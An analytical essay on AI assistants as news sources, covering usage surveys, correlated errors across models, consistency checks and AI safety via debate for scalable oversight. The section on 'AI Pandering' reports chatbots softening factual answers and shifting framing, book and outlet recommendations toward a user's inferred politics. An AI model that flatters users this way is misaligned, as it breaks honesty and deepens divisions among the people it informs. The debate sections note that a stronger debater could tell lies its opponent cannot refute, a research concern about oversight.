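Worldwide, 10% of people use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). Only 1% call a chatbot their main source of news. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. American figures are similar. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 2% of adults said they often got news from chatbots, 7% said sometimes and 16% said rarely.

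These numbers limit how much assistants can be dividing the public now. Suppose that 10% of people use an assistant for news and that they split evenly between two. The chance that two people picked at random both use one, but not the same one, is

$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.005,$$

or one pair in 200. If half of all people used assistants for news, it would be one pair in eight.

People who use chatbots for news also tend to follow the news closely. The Reuters Institute found that 19% of people who are extremely interested in news use chatbots for it, compared with 7% of those who are not very interested. So these users are currently the people most likely to hear about an event some other way. This may not last, since young people are taking up chatbots fastest and may never get into the habit of visiting news sites.

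In 27 countries, 9% of people use chatbots for news, and nearly half of those users (about 4% of all people) say they always or often click through to the original source. They may exaggerate how often they do this, since the Google users in Pew's earlier study rarely clicked a link in an AI summary. But people who choose to ask a chatbot about the news may also be more careful than people who happen to see a summary.

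Neither the Reuters Institute nor Pew reports how many people ask more than one assistant about the news, or whether people on the left and right choose different ones. This is the biggest gap in the evidence on separate audiences. The Reuters Institute found that 16% of people on the far left and 15% on the far right use chatbots for news, but both groups could be using the same chatbot.

Americans do choose other media by party. Pew found that 12% of Republicans and Republican leaners regularly get news from the Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, compared with 2% of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Audiences for partisan television are also fairly separate. *Selective Exposure and Echo Chambers in Partisan Television Consumption* (Broockman and Kalla, 2025) found that about one American in seven watches more than eight hours of partisan television a month, and that few of those who watch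 their own side's channels also watch the other side's.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* raises the possibility that chatbots will also split along ideological lines, and xAI already markets Grok as an alternative to its rivals. But many people choose an assistant because it came with their phone, their employer pays for it or it writes good code. An assistant chosen for such reasons would have politically mixed users. If half of Wexley's parents used assistant A and half used assistant B for reasons unrelated to politics, most families and groups at the school gates would include users of both, and a fact missing from one assistant's answers could spread quickly in conversation. The same split would do more damage if it followed political divisions, because people would then mostly talk to others who had heard the same account.

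### Chatbots that adjust to a user's politics

People who use the same assistant may also get different answers, because the assistant can guess their politics and adjust. *AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok for this in January and February 2026. The researchers had another language model, DeepSeek, play five American political types, ranging from a progressive activist to a right-wing populist, each in three tones of voice. The simulated users argued with the chatbot about immigration, elections and vaccines without stating their ideology. Each conversation ended when the simulated user judged that it had convinced the chatbot or never would. The researchers repeated each combination 100 times.

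According to *AI Pandering*, the chatbots moved towards the user's starting view in 60–90% of conversations. Many of these views were reasonable, which makes the finding less alarming. For example, a chatbot could truthfully agree with the mainstream conservative's argument that vaccines can be beneficial but that people confuse reasonable scepticism with conspiracy theories.

The factual questions are more relevant to whether users come to believe different things. After the arguments, in the same session, the researchers asked the chatbot whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave centrists and liberals a clear "no" more than 85% of the time, but gave one to right-wing populists only 60–70% of the time. Grok gave a clear "no" to liberals about 75% of the time and to the populists 65% of the time. In their other answers, the chatbots typically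 acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before explaining that investigators had found no evidence, so the framing changed more than the factual claim.

They hardly adjusted their answers on other subjects. ChatGPT almost always denied that vaccines do more harm than good, whoever was asking, and its explanation of global warming didn't vary with the user's politics. When the researchers asked for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 instead, the answers depended more on the user's politics.

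Some of this variation has nothing to do with politics, since ChatGPT doesn't give the same user the same answer every time. Take 65% and 85% as its rates of saying a clear "no" to a populist and a liberal. If each asks once, the chance that one gets a clear "no" and the other a hedged answer is

$$0.65 \times 0.15 + 0.35 \times 0.85 \approx 0.40.$$

For two liberals, the chance of a difference is $2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15 \approx 0.26$. So the difference would often occur anyway, and politics adds about 14 percentage points to that chance.

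By a rough comparison, the user's politics mattered more than the choice of assistant on this question. A liberal who switched from ChatGPT to Grok would be about 10 points less likely to get a clear "no", and a populist would see little change. With ChatGPT alone, the gap between liberals and populists was at least 15 points.

An assistant that adjusts its answers to each user's views could divide its own users more than licences divide users of different assistants. A licence changes answers only where the licensed material matters, and it makes the same material available to everyone who uses that assistant. Adjustment can affect answers to any disputed question, even if every company has identical data. It also reinforces existing divisions by giving people the version closest to what they already think, whereas the gaps that licences create may cut across those divisions. Suppose two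 parents in Wexley both use assistant A, which has access to the *Courier*. It tells the one who has been complaining to it about the school board about the neglected roof, and tells the other, who has been complaining about taxes, about the falling enrolment. A second assistant might not correct either of them, because it might adjust to them too.

The chatbots' recommendations could widen the gap. When the simulated users asked for books, Grok recommended conservative authors to the right-wing populists more than 90% of the time and to the progressive activists less than 4% of the time. It also recommended different news outlets to the two groups.

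However, real people are rarely as consistent or as argumentative as DeepSeek's characters, so their politics are harder for a chatbot to guess, which is why Bisbee and colleagues call their estimates a ceiling. They then looked for a similar effect in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with older versions of ChatGPT. They scored the wording of 7,674 political conversations from −1, for terms that liberals prefer, such as "undocumented worker", to +1, for terms that conservatives prefer, such as "illegal immigrant". When a user's score was one point higher, ChatGPT's was about 0.32 points higher.

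ChatGPT therefore adopted some of its users' political vocabulary. This may be weak pandering, or just the ordinary practice of answering people in their own words. The difference in vocabulary doesn't show that users received different facts. It also fits Burn-Murdoch's finding that chatbots pull partisans towards the centre, because a chatbot's answer can be more moderate than the user's views and still be softened to suit her.

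Companies could reduce the problem without buying any data. A study of 16 million chatbot answers about an election found that models can be sensitive to steering, according to Fortune (2025). Cen, one of the researchers, suggests that an assistant should start with a fairly generic answer to a political question and let the user shape the conversation from there. Everyone would then begin with much the same account.

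### How far assistants resemble feeds and channels

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) compares assistants to social media because both are often proprietary and personalised, change frequently and leave researchers little record to examine later. But assistants also differ from social media feeds and television channels in ways that affect what people believe.

| | Social media feed | Fox News or CNN | AI assistant |
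|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the material | An algorithm, partly from accounts the user follows | Editors | The user picks the question, and the assistant picks the sources and facts |
| Whether the source shows | Yes, on each post | The channel is obvious, but not what it leaves out | Sometimes, as links |
| Who gets a different version | Nearly every user | Viewers of the other channel | Users of other assistants, and sometimes users of the same one |
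| Whether people meet other media | Mostly | Yes, but few watch the other side's channels | Nearly all do at present |

The most important difference between an assistant and a news feed is that people have to ask the assistant a question. A parent who asks whether Hill Street School is closing has already heard a rumour about it, so she and her neighbours at least know about the same issue. The Reuters Institute found that the most common use of chatbots for news is to ask follow-up questions, which 42% of users do. These people mostly want more detail about a story they found elsewhere, so their assistants are more likely to differ in how they explain events than in which events they report. But 35% of users ask for the latest news. For them, the assistant selects which events they hear about, as a feed or an editor would, and exclusive sources could matter much more.

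Sources are harder to judge in an assistant's answer than in a feed. A person who sees a post by an activist can discount it. An assistant may combine the activist's claim with a news report in one paragraph, and a few links at the end may not show which source each claim came from. According to Pew, only 24% of Americans who get news from chatbots find it easy to tell what is true.

Assistants might also change people's minds more than feeds do. They answer a person's exact question and respond to their doubts, and 44% of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots. Fox viewers learned from CNN even though they disliked it, so people should be able to learn at least as readily from a product they trust. The weak effects of Facebook's feed are therefore a poor guide to the effects assistants would have if people came to rely on them.

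For now, other media and other people probably fill in much of what an assistant leaves out. Pew found that about three-quarters of Americans discuss the news with others at least sometimes, most often in person. These conversations help people learn about a school closure, which everyone in town has a reason to mention, but are less helpful for learning the details that explain it, such as how long the board put off repairing the roof.

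### A trial that would settle the question

A decisive trial would randomly assign people to versions of one assistant that differ only in their sources, then test what those people know. Researchers could recruit people who already ask an assistant about the news each week and give them an app built on a single model. Only half would get a version that can access a certain outlet. Within each half, the app would remember earlier conversations for some users but not for others. Researchers could then compare the effect of exclusive data with the effect of adjusting to the user.

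The best participants would be people whose usual assistant lacks the outlet. The experiment on X suggests that removing something people are used to can fail to reveal the effect it had when they first got it. Nobody would lose access to news, which should also make the trial easier to justify.

The researchers should save every answer, because they couldn't reconstruct it later. They could then measure exposure directly instead of relying on people's memories. They should test participants on facts that only the chosen outlet reported, facts that everyone reported, and invented facts that would reveal guessing. They should also ask why participants think an event happened, which other sources they used, and whether they think their neighbours have heard the same thing. Since the Fox viewers' opinions returned to normal within two months, the researchers should test everyone again some months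 after the trial ends.

The main difficulty is that most participants won't ask about any particular story. Suppose that 30% of people would know a fact anyway, and that access to the outlet raises this to 60% among those who ask about it. If only 10% ask, knowledge in the whole group rises from 30% to 33%. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$ at the usual threshold of significance, each group needs about

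$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

people, which here is about 3,800. If the researchers paid everyone to ask about the story, as Broockman and Kalla paid people to watch CNN, about 40 people in each group would be enough. That would show whether the assistant can create a difference in knowledge, while the larger trial would show whether it does so in ordinary use. Testing many facts at once would reduce the numbers needed.

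The trial would also need to measure how much knowledge people share. Suppose that half a town uses each version, that a share $p_A$ of one half and $p_B$ of the other know a fact, and that people within each half learn it independently. Two people from the same half both know it with an average probability of $(p_A^2 + p_B^2)/2$. For two people from different halves, the probability is $p_A p_B$. The difference is

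$$\frac{p_A^2 + p_B^2}{2} - p_A p_B = \frac{(p_A - p_B)^2}{2}.$$

If 60% of one half of users and 20% of the other half know a fact, two people from different halves are 8 percentage points less likely to both know it than two people from the same half. If the figures are 45% and 35%, the difference is half a point. Small gaps in knowledge hardly divide people, so researchers should look for large gaps on a few subjects, such as local government, as well as measuring the average gap across all news.

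Conversation could close even a large gap between users of different assistants, but a trial with participants scattered across the country would miss this effect. To measure it, researchers could vary access by town. In some towns every participant would get an assistant that can read the local paper, in others nobody would, and in the rest half would. If participants without access knew more in the mixed towns than in the towns where nobody had it, they must have learned the news through their neighbours.

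## What agreement between assistants proves

Agreement between assistants is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. A parent in Wexley who doubts one assistant's answer can ask another, and she will probably feel surer if the answers match. A consistency check relies on the same reasoning. But assistants often make the same mistakes, and exclusive data could make these shared mistakes more or less common.

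### How alike assistants are now

Wright and colleagues applied their method of counting distinct claims to 27 systems from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families, released between late 2022 and 2025. They asked about 155 topics in 200 wordings, which produced 70 million claims. GPT-5 gave the most varied answers, with an average score of 2,621. The top Google results for the same topics scored 3,110, so their readers would see a wider range of claims than someone who questioned GPT-5 repeatedly.

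Newer models generally made a wider range of claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. Claims also varied more when models had web pages to read, and less in larger models than in small ones. But these scores measure variety within a single system, so two assistants could each make a narrow range of claims and still have few in common.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared different models' answers to requests that have no right answer, such as writing a slogan or a metaphor. The study collected 50 answers to each of 100 requests from 25 models and scored how close the answers were in meaning, where 1 means the texts are identical. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

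Those scores look less striking against a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Half of those pairs scored above about 0.7, so a similarity of 0.71 may mean little more than that both models answered the request. The original pairs still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some of the effect remained. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But neither team collected answers from people, who may also often make that comparison.

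Similar slogans are weak evidence that assistants agree on facts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied 1.67 million fact-checking requests that X users sent to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The two assistants agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated, and on 13.6% one rated the claim true and the other rated it false.

This is far from uniform agreement, but the posts were hard to judge. On a sample of 100, human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Grok's ratings matched theirs 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%.

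People who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. This is some evidence that the left and right choose different assistants, at least among people who check posts on X. The surveys of news habits didn't report whether they do.

Some disagreement between assistants is just noise. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Most answers were reliable, but a handful changed materially from one day to the next. A parent who gets different answers from two assistants might have seen the same difference by asking one assistant twice.

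### Shared mistakes

Comparing two assistants' answers won't reveal an error if both make the same one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. It compared every pair of models, using answers from 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and 71 models on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford.

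On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the models' wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Helm, with four options, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people's wrong answers would probably also match more often than chance. But comparing assistants' answers won't reveal a mistake they share, whatever caused it.

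Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Models sold under different brands can also be very similar. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

Kim and colleagues also had models grade one another. A judge that shares a model's mistake marks the mistake as correct, so judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company.

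Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Spiro compares this with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how much the models have in common. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief, because their errors would depend only on the outcomes. The human figures also come from other research, which may have used easier questions. All three models overestimated how often events would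 happen, which is better evidence of a common bias, though the models are now old.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 more recent models, without web access, on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

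In the study by Manrique and colleagues, the 15 models scored only about 75% on average and the vote beat 11 of them, so someone choosing a model at random would have done better to take the vote. The researchers conclude that voting doesn't help, which is true for anyone who already knows which model is best.

They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this to mean that the models collectively know the answer. This is weak evidence. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that at least one would be right is

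$$1 - 0.75^{15} \approx 0.987.$$

Full Fact found that several chatbots presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere, although some rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Someone in Glasgow could therefore get the same wrong answer from several chatbots.

### Separating accuracy from independence

Two models can share few mistakes because each makes few, or because they make different ones. In November 2026, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the two effects separately. They call it false agreement when two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate of false agreement is

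$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Two models with independent errors will sometimes both be wrong by coincidence, and a positive correlation between their errors increases that overlap. If each model is wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 12% of the time when the correlation is 0.5.

The team tested 15 models with public weights, from five families, on five collections of true and false claims. They took each model's verdict both from its text answer and from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims according to their text answers, and 9.1% according to one kind of probe. Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy, and the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers.

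Choosing models from different families reduced false agreement only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%, even though it lowered the correlation between the probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26. With another kind of probe, false agreement rose slightly. For a parent who wants a reliable second opinion, the second assistant's accuracy therefore matters at least as much as who makes it.

Agreement between two models was better evidence of truth for simple factual statements than for harder material. When both models answered that a simple statement was true, it was false less than 3% of the time. On the three harder collections of statements, typical rates ranged from 8% to 37%. These models answered yes or no without searching or reasoning first, so commercial assistants may do better.

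Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, for example whether 61 is less than 72 and whether it is more. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both must share a mistake.

This test misses consistent errors. If two assistants rely on an outdated school calendar, each will wrongly answer that Hill Street School is staying open and deny that it is closing, without contradicting itself.

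They then trained a detector to pick out false agreements from the models' internal activity. Given one false agreement and one true one, it rated the false one more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar material, but only about 65% on a collection it hadn't seen. A detector that read only one of the two models did just as well, so the first detector was picking up signs of error in a single model rather than anything about the pair. Outsiders couldn't use it on ChatGPT or Claude because they can't see those models' internal activity.

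Adding more models brings quickly diminishing returns. Gorbett and colleagues cite research by Kohli (2026) in which a panel of nine leading models, acting as judges, carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. A standard formula shows how this can happen. If every pair of $n$ voters has errors with correlation $\rho$, they are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. With a correlation of 0.44, nine voters are worth two, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.3.

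### What two matching answers are worth

Shared mistakes weaken a consistency check. Suppose, for example, that two assistants each answer 80% of questions correctly, and that every question has one right option and four wrong ones.

If their errors are independent, both are right on $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of questions and both are wrong on $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$. If their wrong answers are also spread evenly over the four wrong options, a quarter of those joint errors match, which is 1% of all questions. When the assistants agree, the chance that they are right is

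$$\frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.01} \approx 98.5\%.$$

Now suppose that both are wrong on 12% of questions, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and that their wrong answers match in 60% of those cases, as on Helm. Each is still right 80% of the time, so both must be right on $1 - 0.2 - 0.2 + 0.12 = 72\%$ of questions. They give the same wrong answer on $0.12 \times 0.6 = 7.2\%$. Agreement then implies a chance of

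$$\frac{0.72}{0.72 + 0.072} \approx 91\%.$$

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors | Assistant B copies assistant A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% | 80% |
| Same wrong answer | 1% | 7.2% | 20% |
| Chance of being right when they agree | 98.5% | 91% | 80% |
| Share of A's mistakes that B's answer exposes | 95% | 64% | 0% |

When two assistants' errors overlap, an answer they agree on is wrong 9.1% of the time instead of 1.5%, about six times as often. The assistants also agree more often, on 79% of questions instead of 65%, so a user who judged pairs by how often they agreed would prefer the worse pair. Asking a second assistant is still worthwhile, because one assistant alone is wrong 20% of the time, more than twice the 9.1% rate for agreed answers.

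### When a second witness counts

Philosophers worked out the principle behind these figures while considering how ordinary people should choose between experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Someone who has heard the guru learns nothing more by asking one follower or a thousand. Likewise, hearing a rumour from four people who all accepted it uncritically is no better evidence than hearing it from one.

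Goldman makes the point with Bayes' rule. Let $A$ and $B$ mean that two witnesses have each given a certain answer, and let $H$ mean that the answer is right. Once $A$ has testified, $B$'s testimony multiplies the odds that the answer is right by

$$\frac{P(B \mid A, H)}{P(B \mid A, \text{not } H)}.$$

For a blind follower, both probabilities are 1, so the odds don't change. They also don't change if $B$ repeats only 40% of what $A$ believes but is just as likely to repeat a falsehood as a truth, because the ratio is still 1. $B$'s agreement raises the odds that $A$ is right only if $B$ is more likely to agree with $A$ when $A$ is right than when $A$ is wrong.

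In the worked example, the odds that the first assistant's answer is right are 4 to 1. If the two assistants' errors are independent, the second gives the same answer 80% of the time when the first is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong, so agreement multiplies the odds by 16, to 64 to 1. If their errors overlap, the percentages are 90% and 36%, and agreement multiplies the odds by only 2.5, to 10 to 1.

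Goldman thinks a second witness can be independent enough in either of two ways. She might have her own evidence, for example from seeing the event herself, or she might check the first witness's reasons for flaws and end up agreeing. He also concludes that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent of one another.

Jennifer Lackey objects to this way of discounting numbers in her chapter of *The Epistemology of Disagreement* (2013). She argues it is hard to say what kind of dependence would make an extra opinion worthless. People who learned something from the same source may each have judged for themselves whether to trust it, and may be ready to drop the belief if they find a reason to. David Coady also denies that Goldman's principle holds in general, in *When experts disagree*.

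The objection matters for assistants because nearly all of them draw on the same web but choose among its pages separately. If two search systems both pick the *Courier*'s report over a rumour on a forum, their agreement is some evidence that the report is the better source, but not that the reporter counted the board's votes correctly. Goldman could accept this, because under his formula the agreement of anyone who is more likely to repeat truths than falsehoods already counts as evidence.

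Barnett's *Belief dependence* (2019) offers a more practical test, which is whether, before hearing the witnesses, one should have expected them to agree. If their agreement was certain in advance, their shared opinion is worth only as much as one witness's opinion. Two assistants that summarise the same news agency story will almost certainly agree about what it reports, so a parent who knows that they both used it should count them as one witness.

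Independence isn't enough, though. The philosopher Jack Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, argues that ten identical experts who decide separately are like one expert checking the same evidence ten times. Their agreement would mean more if they had different knowledge and skills, because each could then spot errors the others would miss. He adds that experts who explain their reasoning to one another can sometimes rule out mistakes that none could have ruled out alone. On his account, assistants with different documents could be a very good check on one another, provided each can respond to what the others have read.

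### What exclusive data does to the check

Exclusive data could make assistants' errors more independent. If assistant A learns about the school board from the *Courier*, and assistant B from a regional paper that sent its own reporter, then only A will repeat a closing date that the *Courier* misprints. Similarly, a misleading result reached fewer researchers in Zollman's sparse networks. In the worked example, suppose separate sources cut the share of questions that both assistants get wrong from 12% to 6%, and the share of those on which they give the same wrong answer from 60% to 40%. An answer they agreed on would then have a 96.5% chance of being right, instead of 91%.

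This assumes that both assistants stay as accurate as before. But exclusive deals work by keeping sources away from somebody, and an assistant with fewer sources will probably make more mistakes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the deals lower the correlation between errors from 0.5 to 0.3 but raise each assistant's error rate from 20% to 25%. By Gorbett and colleagues' formula, both are then wrong on

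$$0.25^2 + 0.3 \times 0.25 \times 0.75 \approx 11.9\%$$

of questions, which is almost exactly where they started.

A worse problem arises when only one assistant has the report that settles the question. Suppose a parent asks three assistants whether Hill Street School is closing. Assistant A has read the *Courier* and correctly answers yes. Assistants B and C can't read it, so each finds the district's calendar and answers that the school opens on 3 September. If the parent goes with the majority, they will get the wrong answer.

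Goldman's formula shows why B's and C's answers should carry no weight. The district posted its calendar before the board met, so the calendar would have listed 3 September as the opening date whether or not the board then voted to close the school. B and C were therefore equally likely to give their answer in either case, and only A's answer is evidence about the vote.

If this happened often, a panel of assistants could be less reliable than any of its members. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* discusses the general possibility, and exclusive data can easily produce it. Suppose that each of three assistants has sole access to the decisive report on a different 10% of questions, and that on those questions the other two make the same mistake. On the remaining 70%, all three are right. Each assistant is then wrong on the 20% of questions where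 another assistant holds the report, but the majority is wrong on 30%. If the assistants made mistakes independently at the same rate, the majority would be wrong on only about 10%.

The example exaggerates the danger, because exclusive reports are probably decisive on far fewer than 30% of questions and copies often reach other sites. But it shows that exclusive access can make errors more correlated among the assistants it excludes, because they all lack the same document and are likely to use the same substitute.

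Some of the hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark show the effect of a missing document. Two depended on a particular official resolution that the researchers hadn't given the models. All 15 models got one of these questions wrong, and only one model got the other right. Only one model correctly answered a question about a 2024 ruling, which Manrique and colleagues think came too late for the models' training. That model may have guessed, since about four would have been right if all 15 had guessed. But if it did know the ruling, a vote among the models would have rejected its correct answer.

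An assistant that says it found nothing does much less damage to the vote. If B and C had replied that they could find no report of a closure, a sensible check would treat them as abstaining, and A's answer would stand. Post-training therefore affects how well voting works, because it influences whether a model declines to answer or gives its best guess.

### Comparing sources before counting votes

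A better check is to ask each assistant for its sources and their dates, trace copies and summaries back to the original report, and count each original report once, however many assistants repeat it. Sources too old to bear on the question would not count. In Wexley, this would remove the calendar and leave the *Courier*.

The result should still be cautious because it rests on one report, and if the *Courier* got the vote wrong, having more assistants read it wouldn't help. A useful answer might be that one local newspaper reports the closure and no other source confirms or contradicts it. When only one assistant has read a report, the check could also include giving the facts to the others and asking whether anything they have read conflicts with them. The *Courier*'s licence might stop A's maker from sharing the article, but copyright wouldn't protect the fact that the board voted 4 to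 3.

The method needs safeguards against invented sources. When models in the Colombian benchmark answered in their own words, only about half of the laws and rulings they cited were correct. The rest were the wrong ones or didn't exist. An assistant that disagrees with the others and cites an impressive source may therefore be the only one that is right or the only one making something up. Someone has to open the source to find out, which is hard if only A has access to the article.

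Tracing sources will also be imperfect. In the Canadian audit, Claude gave facts from a *Toronto Star* story but credited *Toronto Life*, so counting citations would have made one story look like two independent sources. An answer that comes from training often has no identifiable source. The check could give such answers less weight when they agree, since the models probably learned from much of the same text.

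Nobody seems to have tested whether comparing sources works better than voting when assistants have unequal access to the news. Researchers could test this with three copies of one model, each with a search tool that can exclude chosen websites. For each news story, they would let all three copies read the outlet that broke it, then only one copy, then none of them.

Researchers would have to establish the right answers from official records or later reporting. For each set of answers, they could then compare the simple majority, the result of a vote that counts each original report once, and the answer from the copy with the most access.

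Counting each report once should help most on stories that only one copy can read about and make little difference on widely covered ones. The researchers should include some stories in which the exclusive report was wrong, because otherwise a method that always sided with the assistant holding a rare source would look excellent. They should also repeat the test with different companies' models, whose errors may overlap less than those of three identical copies. Measuring how often agreed answers are right wouldn't take an enormous study. About 135 agreed answers from each pair would give the researchers an 80% chance of telling a pair that is right 91% of the time when it agrees from one that is right 98.5% of the time.

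## Does debate between AI models work better when they know different things?

A consistency check compares models' answers, whereas a debate makes the models argue about them. If assistant A answers that Hill Street School is closing and assistant B answers that it isn't, each tries to persuade a judge and to expose mistakes in the other's case. Different knowledge could make the debate more informative, because each side can bring up facts the other lacks, but it could also leave each side unable to catch the other in a lie. Debate has helped judges in several experiments, but the debaters almost always had the same information.

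### Why a debater needs a well-informed opponent

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks as the winner whichever model gave the most true and useful information. The models train by playing this game many times, and the hope is that honesty is the best way to win.

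"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge has to weigh only the line of argument that the debaters think will decide the matter, rather than everything about the two places. This works if each debater would have raised a better objection had there been one.

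The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues tried this informally with two human debaters who could see a photograph and a judge who couldn't. Each debater could reveal one pixel. If Alice lied about a pixel's colour, Bob could reveal it and win, so he in effect admitted she was right if he left it hidden. But Bob had to see the photograph to know which of her claims to challenge.

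"AI safety via debate" also describes an experiment in which two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. Both saw the whole image, while the judge, another program, saw only six pixels. Neither debater could lie about what a pixel looked like. With six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

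An exclusive licence can leave debaters unevenly matched and hide evidence from one of them and the judge. Irving and colleagues warned that a debater much stronger than its opponent might tell lies the opponent can't refute, and suggested using two copies of one model to keep them even. They also noted that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. Similarly, if only assistant A can read the *Wexley Courier*, neither assistant B nor the judge can check what A says it reported.

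Suppose the judge initially thinks that A's claim about the *Courier*'s report is as likely to be false as true. If B can read the report, exposes 90% of false claims and never discredits a true one, then a claim that survives the debate has a probability of

$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 91\%$$

of being true. If B can't read the report, false claims survive as often as true ones, and the probability stays at 50%.

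### Young's theorem

In *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, examines how much debaters can gain by pooling what they know. Young represents each possible answer as a point in a space with many dimensions. The answers that a model's knowledge allows it to give form a subspace, much as a flat sheet of paper occupies part of a room. An arrow points towards better answers, as defined by the principles the developers want the model to follow, and an answer's score is how far it lies in the arrow's direction.

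The best score a model can reach alone, $K$, is the length of the arrow's shadow on its sheet. If the arrow lies flat on the sheet, $K$ is 1, and if it sticks straight up, $K$ is 0. Young assumes that two debating models can reach any answer in the space their two sheets span together. The other model then captures a further part of the arrow, of length $\eta$, which the first model misses. This part is at right angles to the first model's sheet, so by Pythagoras' theorem the pair can score $\sqrt{K^2 + \eta^2}$. If $K$ belongs to the better of the two models, the gain from debate is

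$$\sqrt{K^2 + \eta^2} - K.$$

| Better model's score alone ($K$) | Useful knowledge only the other has ($\eta$) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.054 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.200 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.371 |

With $K = 0.8$, raising $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.6 makes the gain about 32 times as large. $\eta$ can't go above 0.6 here, because the arrow has length 1 and $K^2 + \eta^2$ can't exceed 1. Young describes a shift from debate hardly mattering, because the gain grows with the square of $\eta$, to debate being essential, because the gain grows in proportion to $\eta$. The shift comes when $\eta$ is about as large as $K$, which is impossible if $K$ is above 0.71. By this measure, debate adds little on subjects that one assistant already handles well, but it could add much more on obscure subjects where both do badly alone.

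Young divides debates into three regimes. With shared knowledge, $\eta$ is zero, and debate does no better than training one model on its own criticism of its answers. With one-sided knowledge, only one debater knows the better answer. With compositional knowledge, the best answer requires knowledge from both debaters. The parent's case is compositional because it requires both the *Courier*'s report on the neglected roof and the state's document on repair grants.

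The second regime is less relevant to exclusive licences than its name suggests. Suppose assistant A knows everything B knows and can also read the *Courier*. Together they can do no better than A alone, so the formula gives a gain of zero. Debate produces a gain only if each model has useful knowledge that the other lacks. This is true even in Young's example of one-sided knowledge, where each model scores 0.71 alone and the two score 1 together. A parent who doesn't know that A is better informed might still benefit from hearing both, but the theorem doesn't measure that.

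### When debaters want to win too much

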